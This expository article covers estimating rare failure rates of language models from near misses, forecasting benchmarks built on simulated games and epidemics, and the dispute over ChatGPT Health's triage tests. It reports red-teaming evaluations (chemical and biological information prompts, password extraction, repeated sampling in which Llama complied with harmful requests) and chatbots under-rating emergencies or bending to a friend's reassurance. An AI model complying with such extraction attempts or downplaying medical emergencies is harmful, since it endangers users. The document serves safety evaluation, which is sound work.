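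Both problems have simple remedies. A contest can give forecasters lottery tickets according to their scores, so that a better score always improves their chance of a prize. A site can weight each day equally, whether or not the question closes early. If a 100-day question resolves after 10 days, its average score should count for only a tenth as much as if it had run the full 100 days. Good Judgment told Sempere and Lawsen that it already knew about the flaw and used a proper score on its private platform for superforecasters.

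## Rare failures of AI models: estimating their frequency from near misses

Near misses, when an event almost happened, are another substitute for missing outcomes. They come from the world instead of from other forecasters, so they can sometimes expose a mistake that all the forecasters share. AI developers have an unusually good supply of near misses, because they can run a model on the same input thousands of times and measure how close it comes to failing. Developers also need this evidence, because they may have to warn before release how often a model will fail over millions of uses, after a test too small to contain a single failure.

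A test that finds no failures does not rule out rare ones. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) cites a safety evaluation in which one kind of misbehavior never appeared in 2,800 runs. At the usual 95% confidence level, that result is compatible with a failure rate of up to about 0.1%, or 1,000 failures in a million uses.

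### From a thousand prompts to a million

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) replace the yes-or-no result of each test with an estimate of p, the probability that the model's response to that prompt will be a failure. They either sample many responses and count the failures, or calculate the probability of one particular bad response from the model's token probabilities. Two prompts that both got safe answers may have failure probabilities of 1 in 3,000 and 1 in 9 million, which makes the first a much nearer miss.

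They then convert each probability to a score,

ψ = −ln(−ln p),

which rises with p. Let S(ψ) be the share of prompts that score above ψ. Under fairly general conditions, the highest values in a large sample follow one of three patterns known from extreme-value statistics. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel pattern, in which the logarithm of S is close to a straight line at high scores:

ln S(ψ) ≈ aψ + b, where a is negative.

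They fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test. Setting S to 1/n gives the score that one prompt in n exceeds, and the failure probability that goes with it:

ψ(n) = −(ln n + b) / a
p(n) = exp(−exp(−ψ(n))).

In a constructed example, a developer tests 1,000 prompts. The highest failure probability is 0.034% and the tenth-highest is 0.00001%, so about 1 prompt in 1,000 has a failure probability of at least 0.034%, and about 1 in 100 has one of at least 0.00001%. The real method fits a line to all ten of the highest probabilities, but this example uses only these two. The line through them has a = −3.32 and b = −13.8, so the score rises by 0.69 each time n grows tenfold.

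| One prompt in | Score ψ | Failure probability |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | −2.77 | 0.00001% |
| 1,000 | −2.08 | 0.034% |
| 10,000 | −1.39 | 1.8% |
| 100,000 | −0.69 | 14% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.00 | 37% |

The last three rows are forecasts. If the developer had collected one response to each of the 1,000 prompts, it would almost certainly have seen no failures. Yet averaging the failure probabilities along the line gives about nine failures per million prompts, an estimate the developer could publish before seeing a failure.

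### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues tested the method on Anthropic's Claude models of the time, using prompts that sought dangerous information about 19 chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 test prompts to forecast the highest failure probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time. But the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, so some of the remaining forecasts must have been off by a factor of thousands. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the ten highest, had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude. Its forecasts were also too low 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the line.

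The line did better at forecasting how common the worst prompts are, meaning those with a failure probability above a set level, such as 50%. It was off by a factor of about 6 on average, compared with more than 4,000 for the bell curve. Jones and colleagues also sampled whole responses from Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted any that contained the key information. Those forecasts were off by a factor of about 1.5 on average, but the test was easier because it covered at most 10,000 prompts and many of the failure probabilities were already high.

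The longest forecasts covered about 1,000 times as many prompts as the test. A popular chatbot answers billions of prompts, so its developer would have to extrapolate much further. Jones and colleagues also assume that users will send the same mix of prompts as in the test. For now the method seems good enough to flag a risk that an ordinary test would miss, but a tenfold error could make a 0.1% risk look like a 1% risk, or the reverse.

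### Why the forecast usually runs high, and sometimes far too low

*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) explains where the errors come from. Some of the error comes from chance in which prompts the test includes, and this usually makes the forecast too high. The method treats the top score among 1,000 prompts as a one-in-1,001 score. On a logarithmic scale, the top prompt is on average rarer than that, and the mismatch is smaller for lower-ranked prompts. Scores therefore seem to climb faster with rarity than they do, which makes the extended line too steep.

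The bias can be large. If the line in the example were exactly true, then by Schwarzer and Niekum's constants, the average predicted score for the one-in-100,000 prompt over repeated tests of 1,000 prompts would correspond to a failure probability of about 35%, instead of the true 14%. Assigning slightly different ranks to the top scores removes the bias, but the estimates still vary by chance from test to test.

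A second source of error is that the tail may not be straight. The line will be too high if the highest scores level off and too low if they climb faster and faster.

The most dangerous error occurs when the test lacks a rare kind of input. If 1 prompt in 10,000 is of an especially risky kind, a test of 1,000 prompts has a 90% chance of containing none, while a million uses will include about 100. The ten highest scores then come only from ordinary prompts. Something similar may happen with real users. Schwarzer and Niekum took prompts marked as toxic from WildChat, a collection of chatbot conversations, and scored each by the probability that a model's response would begin with an offensive word. The forecast of the highest score was too low for all eleven models they tried, by a factor of about 60 in one set of prompts they show in detail.

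A developer therefore cannot treat the usual overestimate as a safety margin. It disappears in the cases where a margin would matter most.

### Training a model to fail predictably

If common inputs carry no information about rare ones, a better formula will not help. Schwarzer and Niekum instead change the model so that the existing formula works. They repeatedly split a large set of inputs at random into a small "test" and a large "deployment", forecast the highest deployment scores from the test, and train the model to reduce

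loss = Σ wⱼ (forecastⱼ − actualⱼ)²,

where j runs over the highest deployment scores and the weights wⱼ give each order of magnitude of deployment size equal importance.

Training a model to make its failures more predictable can also make them more likely. In one run without a safeguard, which used the same split throughout, the squared forecast error fell from 2.9 to 0.33, but the highest probability of a failure rose from about 11% to over 50%. Schwarzer and Niekum's main method therefore uses an input's score to adjust the model only when the adjustment would lower that score. It also adds a loss term that preserves the model's normal behavior.

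They tried this in two settings. In the password game, a small language model holds a secret password and users try to extract it. About 0.3% of the prompts are of an especially effective kind, so a test of 44 prompts usually contains none and a deployment of 891 prompts usually contains at least one. In the gridworld, an agent crosses a small grid to reach a goal, and about 0.15% of the layouts are full of traps. The table shows how many times smaller the squared forecast error became on new passwords and layouts. "Correction" means adjusting the forecasts afterward with a formula fitted to past errors.

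| Method | Password game | Gridworld |
|---|---|---|
| Correction only | under 6 | 6 |
| Training to reduce failures | under 6 | 15 |
| Training to reduce failures, plus correction | under 6 | 26 |
| Forecastability training | about 60 | 14 |
| Forecastability training, plus correction | about 75 | 52 |

In the password game, the added objective lowered the worst leak probability about as much as direct training against leaks did. In the gridworld, it improved the agent's worst result somewhat more than direct training did.

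These results are encouraging but come from favorable conditions. Schwarzer and Niekum built both settings so that the original forecast would usually fail, and the training data included the rare kind of input. A first run on a larger model reduced the error by a factor of only 1.44, partly because the original forecast was already fairly good. A redesigned game gave factors above 130. On the toxic WildChat prompts, a gentler version of the training reduced the error by a factor of 3.2. The method would not help with a kind of attack that nobody had thought to include in the training data.

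Training a model on near misses can also make them unreliable for estimating how often it fails. The password score covers only the first token of a reply, so a trained model could have learned to leak the password a few words later. Schwarzer and Niekum checked 8,064 longer replies from a mid-sized model. The original leaked the password in 388 of them, and the trained version leaked it in none.

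### Making failures common enough to count

Estimating p for a single prompt is expensive when p is small, since a failure rate of 0.01% produces only one failure in 10,000 responses on average. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, reduce the cost with *importance sampling*. They alter the model internally so that it fails more often, sample responses from the altered version, and weight each failure by

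probability under the original model / probability under the altered model.

The average of these weights, counting safe responses as zero, estimates the original model's failure rate. If half of the altered model's responses are failures, and it is 5,000 times as likely as the original to produce each of them, the estimate is 0.5/5,000, or 0.01%. Angell and colleagues could estimate rates of about this size from 500 responses, and overall they needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than direct counting would require.

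Testing a model with one response per request can miss most of the harmful requests it will sometimes comply with. In one test, Llama-3.1-8B answered each of 313 harmful requests once and complied with 1.6% of them. Over 10,000 responses to each request, it complied at least once with 74% of them. Innocent rewording could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude, so one prompt is a poor guide to a whole topic. Estimates from many prompts were more useful, and those from 30% of a set of 7,725 reworded requests accurately forecast the worst cases in the other 70%.

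The method requires access to the model's internals and a reliable way to recognize failures. Angell and colleagues used AI judges, which can make mistakes. The definition of failure also matters. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) found that the ratios between models' failure rates changed depending on how broadly failure was defined.

The altered model must also fail in the same ways as the original. Reichherzer and colleagues found that reweighting worked well on short pieces of code with one possible error, but was sometimes far off on longer ones, where the altered model did not always reproduce every kind of error. Their own method also extrapolates. It reverses the change that safety training made to a model's token probabilities, then continues in the same direction, past the model's state before that training, until failures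 are common. It then measures how fast the failure rate is changing and uses that trend to estimate the rate for the finished model. Of 41 estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of the rate found by direct counting.

A developer choosing among such methods has to decide which errors are worse. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, propose a penalty for an estimate p when the true probability is q:

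penalty = ∫ (t − q)(t + ε)^(−α) dt, from t = q to t = p.

The small constant ε keeps the penalty finite when the estimate is zero, and α sets the balance between the penalties for underestimates and overestimates. If ε is ignored, an estimate ten times too low gets the same penalty as one ten times too high when α is 1.5, and almost five times the penalty when α is 2. The score is proper, so it does not reward deliberate exaggeration, but the choice of α can change which imperfect method scores best. In tests on three small models, a method with little bias scored best on two of them when both kinds of error counted about equally. A method that tended to overestimate could score best when underestimates were penalized much more heavily.

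### Near misses and other disasters

An advisor on floods or epidemics could learn from near misses in a similar way. Suppose a levee is 8 meters high and the river has never topped it. The river rises above 5 meters about once in 5 years and above 6 meters about once in 25. If reaching each further meter is five times rarer, the river will top the levee about once in 625 years, a yearly risk of 0.16%.

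A developer who rewarded the advisor only for predicting whether the river would top the levee would have only "no" outcomes to train on. Rewarding forecasts of the river's highest level, with a score such as the CRPS, lets the advisor learn from each year's outcome. In 1,000 years of records from similar rivers, about 40 floods would pass 6 meters and only one or two would pass 8. The experiments above concern models' own failures, so they don't show how well an advisor trained this way would forecast the rarest floods.

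Near misses can be used to estimate the frequency of disasters only if the two share causes and differ in severity. If a dam upstream has a 0.5% chance of collapsing each year and flooding the town, the true yearly risk is about 0.66%, four times the forecast. This risk can't be inferred from ordinary high water, just as a new kind of attack can't be inferred from ordinary prompts. Even an advisor that passed a tail calibration check for 6-meter floods could be badly wrong about 8-meter floods.

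Extrapolating from near misses can also overstate a risk. An animal virus may infect people often without being able to spread between them. Extrapolating from its many small outbreaks would overstate the risk of an epidemic, because they stay small due to this inability to spread rather than luck. If the virus then mutated and began to spread between people, extrapolating from the old outbreaks would understate the risk.

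Developers can guard against the first error by listing the ways a disaster could happen without the usual kind of near miss, and estimating the frequency of each separately. For the dam, the evidence would have to come from engineers' inspections and the record of similar dams, because the river's history contains none.

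## Epidemics and hyperinflation: a test that reverses the ranking of models

An epidemic that has doubled every ten days for two months will eventually stop doubling, but the case counts so far don't show when, so an advisor has to decide how far to extend the trend. *Is Capability a Liability?* (Merrill, Lee and Karger, 2026) found that more capable language models made worse long-range forecasts of quantities that grow this way. But they did better on the simpler question of whether the outcome would pass one chosen level, so a developer could pick a different advisor depending on which score they used. A few enormous overestimates probably explain much of the reversal, which did not appear in a later test.

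### A strategy game as a source of outcomes

The main test, ForecastBench-Sim, uses Freeciv, an open-source strategy game in which computer-controlled civilizations found cities, trade and fight. The program plays a game to turn 60 and writes a report of about 350 lines on each civilization's treasury, territory, population and history. A language model reads the report and forecasts outcomes such as the size of one civilization's treasury at turn 270. The program then plays the rest of the game and scores the forecast.

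The outcome exists only on the developer's computer, so no model can have read about it. This avoids the leaks that Paleka and colleagues found in tests on past events. *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026) adds that a developer can generate as many large shocks as needed rather than wait for them, and can replay a game with one thing changed. *FutureSim* (2026) instead replays real news from after the models' training ended, which keeps the complexity of the real world but also its shortage of rare events.

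### Opposite verdicts on the same forecasts

Merrill and colleagues compared 28 models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to Claude Opus 4.6. They measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many standard tests. Each model forecast the 10th, 25th, 50th, 75th and 90th percentiles of about 330 quantities at each of seven horizons, from 30 to 210 turns ahead. They scored these forecasts with the CRPS, which adds up the Brier score over every threshold.

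More capable models tended to be more accurate at 30 turns but less accurate at 210 turns. The rank correlation between capability and accuracy was +0.67 at 30 turns and −0.42 at 210, though the second figure is uncertain (95% interval −0.72 to −0.02). On yes-or-no questions about the same games, such as whether a treasury would be larger than at turn 60, the correlation between capability and accuracy, measured by Brier score, was +0.45.

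The type of question does not explain the difference. For the four quantities that often fall (treasury, territory, population and number of cities), Merrill and colleagues used each model's percentiles to calculate its probability that the outcome would exceed a middling value. The correlation was +0.50 when they scored these probabilities with the Brier score and −0.51 when they scored the original percentiles with the CRPS.

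The reversal was stronger both among OpenAI's ten models and among the most capable models from each of 16 release families. But it depended heavily on treasuries, which fell more than 40% from their peak in 91% of games. For the other three quantities, the correlation at 210 turns was −0.26, which could easily be due to chance.

### Finding the fault with pinball loss

*Pinball loss* scores one percentile at a time. For a percentile level τ (0.9 for the 90th percentile), an estimate q and an outcome y,

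pinball loss = τ(y − q) if y is above q,
pinball loss = (1 − τ)(q − y) if y is below q.

At the 90th percentile, pinball loss adds 0.9 for each case by which the outcome exceeds the estimate and 0.1 for each case by which it falls short. Raising the estimate by one case therefore lowers the expected loss as long as the outcome has more than a 10% chance of being higher, so the best estimate is the true 90th percentile. Averaging the loss over all percentile levels and doubling it gives the CRPS, so the losses at individual levels can show which part of a forecast is inaccurate.

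In the game, the correlation between capability and accuracy at the 90th percentile fell from +0.78 at 30 turns to −0.57 at 210 turns. At the 10th percentile it hardly changed. The more capable models extended the growth further and raised their upper estimates, which led to large errors when the growth ended. Their lower estimates did not stand out, but they were still poor. Lee and colleagues report that at the longest horizons, treasuries fell below the stated 10th percentile about half the time, rather than the expected 10%.

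A high upper estimate is not necessarily a mistake. Suppose a measles season brings either 500 cases or 18,000, and two advisors give different 90th percentiles:

| Outcome | Loss for an estimate of 2,000 | Loss for an estimate of 20,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary season (500 cases) | 150 | 1,950 |
| Severe season (18,000 cases) | 14,400 | 200 |

The higher estimate has the lower expected loss if the chance of a severe season is above about 11%. A hospital that prepares one bed per forecast case faces the same losses if each missing bed does nine times as much harm as each unused one. If a missing bed does 99 times as much harm, preparing for 20,000 cases is better if that chance is above about 1%, so one hospital might reasonably call the higher estimate alarmist while another relies on it.

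### Simulated epidemics and a straight line

To find out what kind of series causes the reversal, Merrill and colleagues simulated 50 epidemics with the standard SIR model, which sorts people into susceptible, infected and recovered. Each day's new infections are

β × S × I / N,

where S is the number of susceptible people, I the number infected, N the population and β the transmission rate. While nearly everyone is susceptible, infections grow exponentially. At some point between day 70 and day 149, a public-health intervention cuts β by 30% to 70%, and cases eventually decline. The language models saw 60 days of rising counts, with no explanation of what the numbers were, and forecast up to 210 days ahead. The correlation between capability and accuracy was −0.62.

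The control series rose in a straight line and then dropped suddenly. The correlation was +0.61 for these series and +0.70 when the drop was permanent. A sudden drop alone therefore does not cause the reversal.

The control also limits how wrong a forecast is likely to be. A series at 100 cases a day that kept doubling every ten days would reach 210 million a day after 210 more days, though the largest simulated population was one million. A series that rose by one case a day would reach only 310 in the same time. The comparison can't show how much of the result comes from capable models handling fast growth poorly and how much comes from a score that a few very large errors can dominate. Merrill and colleagues also did not test fast growth that continues, where a steep forecast would have been right.

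### Larger models and post-training

Capable models differ from weaker ones in many ways, so Merrill and colleagues also compared four versions of one model, Llama 3.1. They used two sizes, with 70 billion and 405 billion parameters, each before and after *post-training*, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. The table shows the median CRPS (lower is better) for forecasts of 100 simulated epidemics, 210 days ahead.

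| Size | Before post-training | After post-training |
|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | 190 | 230 |
| 405 billion | 680 | 23,000 |

Both size and post-training made the forecasts worse, and the combination was much worse than either alone. Post-training increased the error at least tenfold on 41% of the epidemics for the smaller model and 63% for the larger one. On straight-line series, the four medians were all between 5 and 7. In forecasts 16 days ahead, post-training did not increase the error tenfold on any epidemic.

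Averages for the epidemics are hard to interpret. Even after Merrill and colleagues dropped the most extreme tenth of results at each end, the larger assistant's average CRPS was 36 quadrillion, although the population was at most a million. Each model also had to continue a list of numbers without instructions, which is an unusual task for an assistant. Post-training combines several kinds of training, including instruction following and safety, so the experiment does not show which one made the forecasts worse.

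### Real epidemics, house prices and hyperinflation

Merrill and colleagues then gave the models real data, again as bare numbers.

| Data | Forecast range | Correlation between capability and accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 cases in 60 countries | 30 to 210 days | −0.54 |
| House prices in 19 US metropolitan areas, from December 2005 | 36 months | −0.67 |
| Consumer prices in 12 hyperinflations | 12 to 48 months | −0.59 |
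| US measles, 1,339 seasons | 2 weeks | +0.64 |
| US measles, 1,339 seasons | 20 weeks | −0.41 |
| US influenza, recent seasons | – | +0.14 |
| US influenza, severe seasons of 1919–1951 | – | +0.22 |

Neither influenza result differs clearly from zero, and the historical one covers only seven models. Merrill and colleagues had predicted that only fast growth followed by a break would cause the reversal. They think influenza did not rise steeply enough to cause it, so the effect does not extend to all disease data.

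The COVID-19, housing and hyperinflation cases were chosen because the growth had ended. Testing forecasters only on such cases penalizes anyone who gave continued growth its fair probability, which is the opposite of the bias that comes from testing them only on disasters. The measles data are better evidence because they include every state and season from 1928 to 1962 that met a few conditions, such as a peak of at least 50 reported cases in a week. But the measles result is also fragile, since the correlation at 16 weeks weakened from −0.40 to −0.20 without the three models from the French company Mistral.

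### Telling the model what the numbers are

A person who knew the numbers were epidemic cases would expect them to peak. Merrill and colleagues therefore gave the models hints. A general reminder that "the current trend may or may not continue" made little difference for COVID-19 or hyperinflation, though it weakened the reversal for house prices.

Naming the subject helped more, but not in every case. Including the country and start date of a COVID-19 series in the prompt raised the correlation from −0.49 to +0.39. Some of this improvement may come from memory, since a model given the country and date may recall what happened next. For measles, telling the model in one sentence that the numbers tracked a communicable disease raised the 20-week correlation from −0.50 to −0.08.

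Naming the country and period did not help with hyperinflation forecasts, even though the models could identify the crises. When Merrill and colleagues asked four models what was happening to each of the 12 economies at the time, 46 of the 48 answers identified the inflationary crisis. In one forecast for Brazil, based on data from 1985 to 1989, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote that "hyperinflation could also stabilize (currency reform)" but still followed the trend. Its median forecast was about seven million times the eventual outcome. A user who read only the explanation might have thought the forecast allowed for a reform.

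More reasoning does not seem to fix the problem either. When three of the most capable models repeated 300 measles forecasts with extended reasoning, their long-range scores barely changed.

### Usually too low, occasionally absurdly high

Most of the upper estimates were too low, so these results don't show that capable models are alarmist. For the four game quantities that often fall, 61% of outcomes at the longest horizon stayed below the models' 90th percentiles. For measles 16 weeks ahead, only 21% did. The more capable models came closer to the correct 90% in both cases.

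Merrill and colleagues explain that high estimates are more accurate in severe seasons but less accurate in ordinary ones, which are more common. This explanation needs some adjustment for measles, because if outcomes exceeded the upper estimate about four times out of five, overestimates were uncommon and must have been very large to reverse the ranking. At 20 weeks, five models had an average CRPS above 100,000 cases, while the Mistral models averaged about 400 at 16 weeks. Over 1,339 seasons, a single forecast with a CRPS of 134 million would bring a model's average to 100,000. Using ranks reduces such a model's influence on the correlation, but one extreme forecast can still put the model in last place.

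The Brier scores support this reading. Merrill and colleagues scored the measles forecasts at nine thresholds, from the 10th to the 90th percentile of outcomes, and more capable models did better at all nine. Since the CRPS covers every threshold, the reversal almost certainly comes from thresholds higher than nearly every outcome. There are far more of these when the CRPS counts each additional case equally, because the range from 10,000 to 10 million cases is about a thousand times as wide as the range from 0 to 10,000.

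Dividing each score by the typical size of the quantity did not remove the reversal. The hyperinflation scores were already scaled this way, and scaled scores for the four game quantities still gave −0.49. But such scaling only changes the units, so a forecast a million times too high is still penalized about a thousand times as much as one a thousand times too high. Scoring the logarithm of the case count would treat a tenfold overestimate and a tenfold underestimate alike, and the score would still be proper. Rescoring the same forecasts on that scale would show how much of the reversal depends on a few enormous numbers.

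The more capable models were probably the better advisors for a city that wants to know whether measles cases will pass an ordinary level. A health agency that automatically buys supplies in proportion to the forecast's 90th percentile could waste its whole budget on one absurd estimate, although a person would notice a forecast larger than the state's population. The hardest case is a city that asks about an epidemic worse than any on record, because the nine thresholds do not reach that high and the CRPS results suggest that some capable models gave far too much probability to impossible numbers. If the city acts at a probability of 0.5%, such forecasts would be alarmist in the ordinary sense.

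### A thousand futures for each world

In the original benchmark, each game had only one future. Lee, Merrill and colleagues (2026), in a November paper also called *ForecastBench-Sim*, replayed each world 1,000 times with different random numbers. The share of replays in which an event happens is a close estimate of its true probability. For a 1% risk, the standard error is about 0.3 percentage points, so a single question can show that a forecast of 1% was better than one of 0.1%. Showing this with real outcomes and the Brier score takes about 2,000 questions.

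The reversal did not appear in the November test. Among 24 models, including newer ones such as Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the correlation between capability and accuracy on Freeciv's numerical questions was +0.59, and positive at every horizon. This does not settle whether the earlier result came from unscaled scores, because besides scaling its scores, the November test stopped at 150 turns ahead instead of 210 and left out treasuries, where the reversal had been strongest.

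More capable models also did better on simulated epidemics, with a correlation of +0.75 when there was no vaccination. Here the prompt described the disease, and the population of 5,000 limited the forecasts. Even so, only 7 of the 24 models beat a textbook SIR calculation based on the same information.

Lee and colleagues again found that upper estimates were too low. Outcomes should exceed a forecast's 75th percentile 25% of the time, but they exceeded it 56% of the time at the longest horizon in Freeciv and 82% of the time at 20 weeks in the same measles data. In a smaller matched set of measles forecasts, naming the subject raised this share from 86% to 92%. The hints in the earlier study may therefore have improved scores partly by lowering the forecasts, which would prevent wild overestimates but make underestimates more common.

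The models made the opposite error on yes-or-no questions about rare events. In Micropolis, an open-source version of the city-building game SimCity, 940 questions had a true probability of 5% or less, with an average of 1.5%. The models' average forecasts ranged from 5% to 30%, with the more capable models generally closer to the truth. Some of this gap arises because Lee and colleagues selected these questions for their low true probability, and a forecaster with incomplete information will tend to be too high on such questions. Asking about a single danger may also lead an advisor to give a more alarming answer. In a smaller test with eight models, the average forecast for rare events was about 15 percentage points too high when the models answered one question at a time, and 7 points too high when they answered 50 together.

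Lee and colleagues suggest using simulated worlds for reinforcement learning. A developer could reward a model for how close its forecast came to the replay probability, which would remove most of the luck from each reward. This reward would also make GRPO's division by the standard deviation much less harmful, because the target would no longer switch between 0 and 1. But the model might learn how often disasters occur in SimCity rather than how to judge evidence about real ones. Nobody has yet tested whether training in simulated worlds improves forecasts of real events.

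## Medical emergencies: the dispute over how to test ChatGPT Health

Tests of medical advisors usually compare the advice with what doctors would have recommended, because nobody can replay a patient's asthma attack to find out how likely it was, as a developer can with events in a simulation. In February 2026, researchers made headlines when they reported from one such test that ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's chatbot for health questions, rated 52% of emergencies as less urgent than they were. Other researchers then gave the same emergencies to six other models and got rates from 17% to 50%, depending on how they asked for the answer.

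### 960 answers about 60 cases

*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) tested the chatbot within days of its launch in January. The researchers wrote 30 medical scenarios, each in two versions, one with only symptoms and history and one that added findings such as lab results. Each of the 60 cases had 16 variants, which changed the patient's race and sex and sometimes added a friend's opinion or an obstacle to getting care. The researchers asked the chatbot for a short explanation, its level of confidence and one of four letters, from A (stay at home) to D (go to the emergency room now).

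Three physicians used medical guidelines to set the correct answers. They accepted either of two neighboring letters for half of the cases and only one letter for the other half. The table covers the cases with a single correct answer.

| Correct advice | Answers | Correct | Too low | Too high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: monitor at home | 128 | 35.2% | – | 64.8% |
| B: see a doctor within weeks | 128 | 93.0% | 6.2% | 0.8% |
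| C: see a doctor within 24–48 hours | 160 | 76.9% | 1.2% | 21.9% |
| D: go to the emergency room now | 64 | 48.4% | 51.6% | – |

Whenever the chatbot rated an emergency too low, it recommended C, and it never sent a patient who could have stayed at home to the emergency room. It therefore treated emergencies as less urgent than they were and minor complaints as slightly more urgent. Random errors would not produce this pattern, because cases at the middle levels can be rated too high or too low, yet they had the fewest errors.

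The chatbot's stated confidence did little to identify its mistakes. According to Ramaswamy and colleagues' replies to their reviewers, its stated confidence averaged 79.3% for correct answers and 76.1% for incorrect ones, and did not predict which answers to the same case were right. This figure was also unsuitable for a warning, because 80% confidence in answer C does not tell the patient how likely an emergency is.

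### Two illnesses behind the 52%

The 64 emergency answers came from only four cases: an asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis (DKA), a dangerous complication of diabetes, each with and without test results. After a reviewer questioned the small number, Ramaswamy and colleagues added four textbook emergencies. Ramaswamy and colleagues' supplement gives the number of answers that were too low:

| Emergency | With test results | Symptoms only |
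|---|---|---|
| Asthma attack | 13 of 16 | 15 of 16 |
| DKA | 5 of 16 | 0 of 16 |
| Stroke, severe allergic reaction, meningitis and torn aorta, combined | 0 of 64 | 0 of 64 |

The 52% miss rate comes from the original 64 answers, which covered only two illnesses. Their miss rates were 88% and 16%, and a third illness could have had almost any rate. The 16 variants of each case are also nearly copies of one another, and a reviewer objected that "the model isn't truly being stress tested 960 times". The uncertainty is therefore larger than the margin of about 12 percentage points that 64 independent answers would give. Including the textbook emergencies lowers the overall rate to 33 of 192, or about one in six. Neither figure estimates how often ChatGPT Health misses real emergencies, because nobody chose the cases to match the ones that users bring.

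The study did find a specific fault, though, in the chatbot's answers on asthma and DKA. Both illnesses can worsen within hours, so good advice depends on forecasting the patient's condition, but the chatbot seems to have relied too much on the patient's current state. The asthma patient had used his inhaler four times, and his blood tests showed a slight buildup of carbon dioxide. The chatbot identified this as an early sign that he was not breathing well enough, but treated his ability to speak in full sentences as reassuring. In Word & Brown's *ChatGPT Health ‘Under-Triaged’ Half Of Medical Emergencies In A New Study*, a reprinted news story, Ramaswamy says the chatbot seemed to be "waiting for the emergency to become undeniable". Several of the DKA answers likewise identified the condition but treated the patient's stable state as reassuring.

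### A friend's reassurance and the crisis messages

Some variants included a remark such as "My friend said it's nothing serious". In the borderline cases, where doctors accepted two answers, these remarks made the chatbot depart from its usual answer more often, in 13.3% of responses (32 of 240) instead of 3.3% (8 of 240). Ramaswamy and colleagues report an odds ratio of 11.7 (95% interval 3.7 to 36.6), from a statistical model that allows for differences between cases. The raw counts give an odds ratio of about 4.5.

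The effect was less dangerous than the odds ratio suggests. Of the 32 changed answers that followed a remark, 30 stayed within the range that doctors accepted. Some remarks were falsely alarming instead of reassuring, and only 21 of all 40 changes were toward less urgent care. In the clear cases that needed prompt or emergency care, the remarks did not significantly affect how often the chatbot recommended care that was not urgent enough.

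The study also tested a banner that directs people with suicidal thoughts to a crisis line. Ramaswamy and colleagues collected 224 answers about seven patients and found that the banner appeared inconsistently. For one patient who had thought of a specific method, the banner appeared in all 16 answers when the prompt contained only symptoms, and in none of the 16 when the prompt also included normal lab results. Normal lab results are almost irrelevant to the risk of suicide, but adding them apparently stopped the banner from appearing.

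In Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026), the senior author, Girish Nadkarni, calls ChatGPT Health's crisis alerts "inverted relative to clinical risk". The evidence for this is weaker than his wording suggests. By the supplement's counts, the alert appeared in 16 of 96 answers (17%) to patients who had named a method of self-harm and in 25 of 128 (20%) to those who had not. One patient in each group accounted for nearly all of the alerts, so replacing those two patients could have reversed the order.

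### OpenAI's objection

An OpenAI spokesperson told Healthcare Brew (2026) that the study of ChatGPT Health was "a misleading reflection of its performance in real-world scenarios". The company mainly objected that the prompt demanded an immediate choice, whereas people normally have a conversation with the chatbot. In *Benchmark bickering*, Kucharski quotes a member of OpenAI's health team who said the company had repeated the test with free-form answers and follow-up questions allowed, and that the model asked for more context in more than 80% of the apparently concerning cases.

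Asking for context is better than false reassurance, but it still doesn't tell the patient to go to the emergency room. The quoted result doesn't show what the model advised once it had the information, or how it would handle a case where the patient never replied.

Reviewers had raised the same objection before publication and suggested letting the chatbot answer freely. Ramaswamy and colleagues kept the letters because they make answers easy to score consistently, but acknowledged this could hide more hedged advice. They conceded that the emergency sample was small but maintained that the failures "are not ambiguous". They also argued that real users, who often leave out important details, were unlikely to get better advice.

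### The same cases in four formats

*Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) tested OpenAI's objection on other models. The first study used 17 new scenarios and five leading models. Accuracy was 63.6% with a prompt like the original one and 70.1% when the models replied freely to messages like those a patient might write. In an asthma case, three models chose emergency care in 0% to 24% of attempts when they had to pick a letter but recommended the emergency room every time in free text, so the forced choice seemed to be causing the failures.

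The second study suggested the opposite. It tested six models on the baseline variant of the original 60 cases. A clinician checked the versions rewritten in a patient's words, and two AI judges converted the free-text answers into letters. The last column covers only the four asthma and DKA cases.

| Format | Acceptable advice, all cases | Emergencies rated too low |
|---|---|---|
| Original prompt, forced letter | 81.8% | 16.7% |
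| Original wording, free text | 80.6% | 35.4% |
| Patient's words, free text | 78.7% | 50.0% |
| Patient's words, forced letter | 84.4% | 20.8% |

Asking for a letter answer instead of free text, with the patient's message unchanged, cut the rate of missed emergencies from 50% to 21%. Fraile Navarro and colleagues think the main reason for the reversal is that someone must turn a free-text answer into a letter before scoring it. They also note that the first study changed several things at once and that some of its patient messages left out measurements. They have dropped their earlier claim that natural conversation generally rescues performance. Their title originally attributed the problem to the format, "not model capability", which became "not only model capability" in the October 2026 version.

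The format can't fully explain ChatGPT Health's results either. Fraile Navarro and colleagues also gave GPT-5.2 all 16 variants of the symptoms-only asthma case with the original prompt. It chose the emergency room every time, while ChatGPT Health had chosen it once. ChatGPT Health was running on a smaller model at the time, so OpenAI's choice of model may have mattered as much as the researchers' choice of prompt.

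In the same experiment, the friend's remarks strongly affected one model's answers. When the DKA patient had no test results, Claude Opus 4.6 chose the emergency room in all eight variants without a remark, but in only one of the eight with a remark. The second study left out these remarks, so its 17% may be too optimistic for some models.

### Advice with an "if" in it

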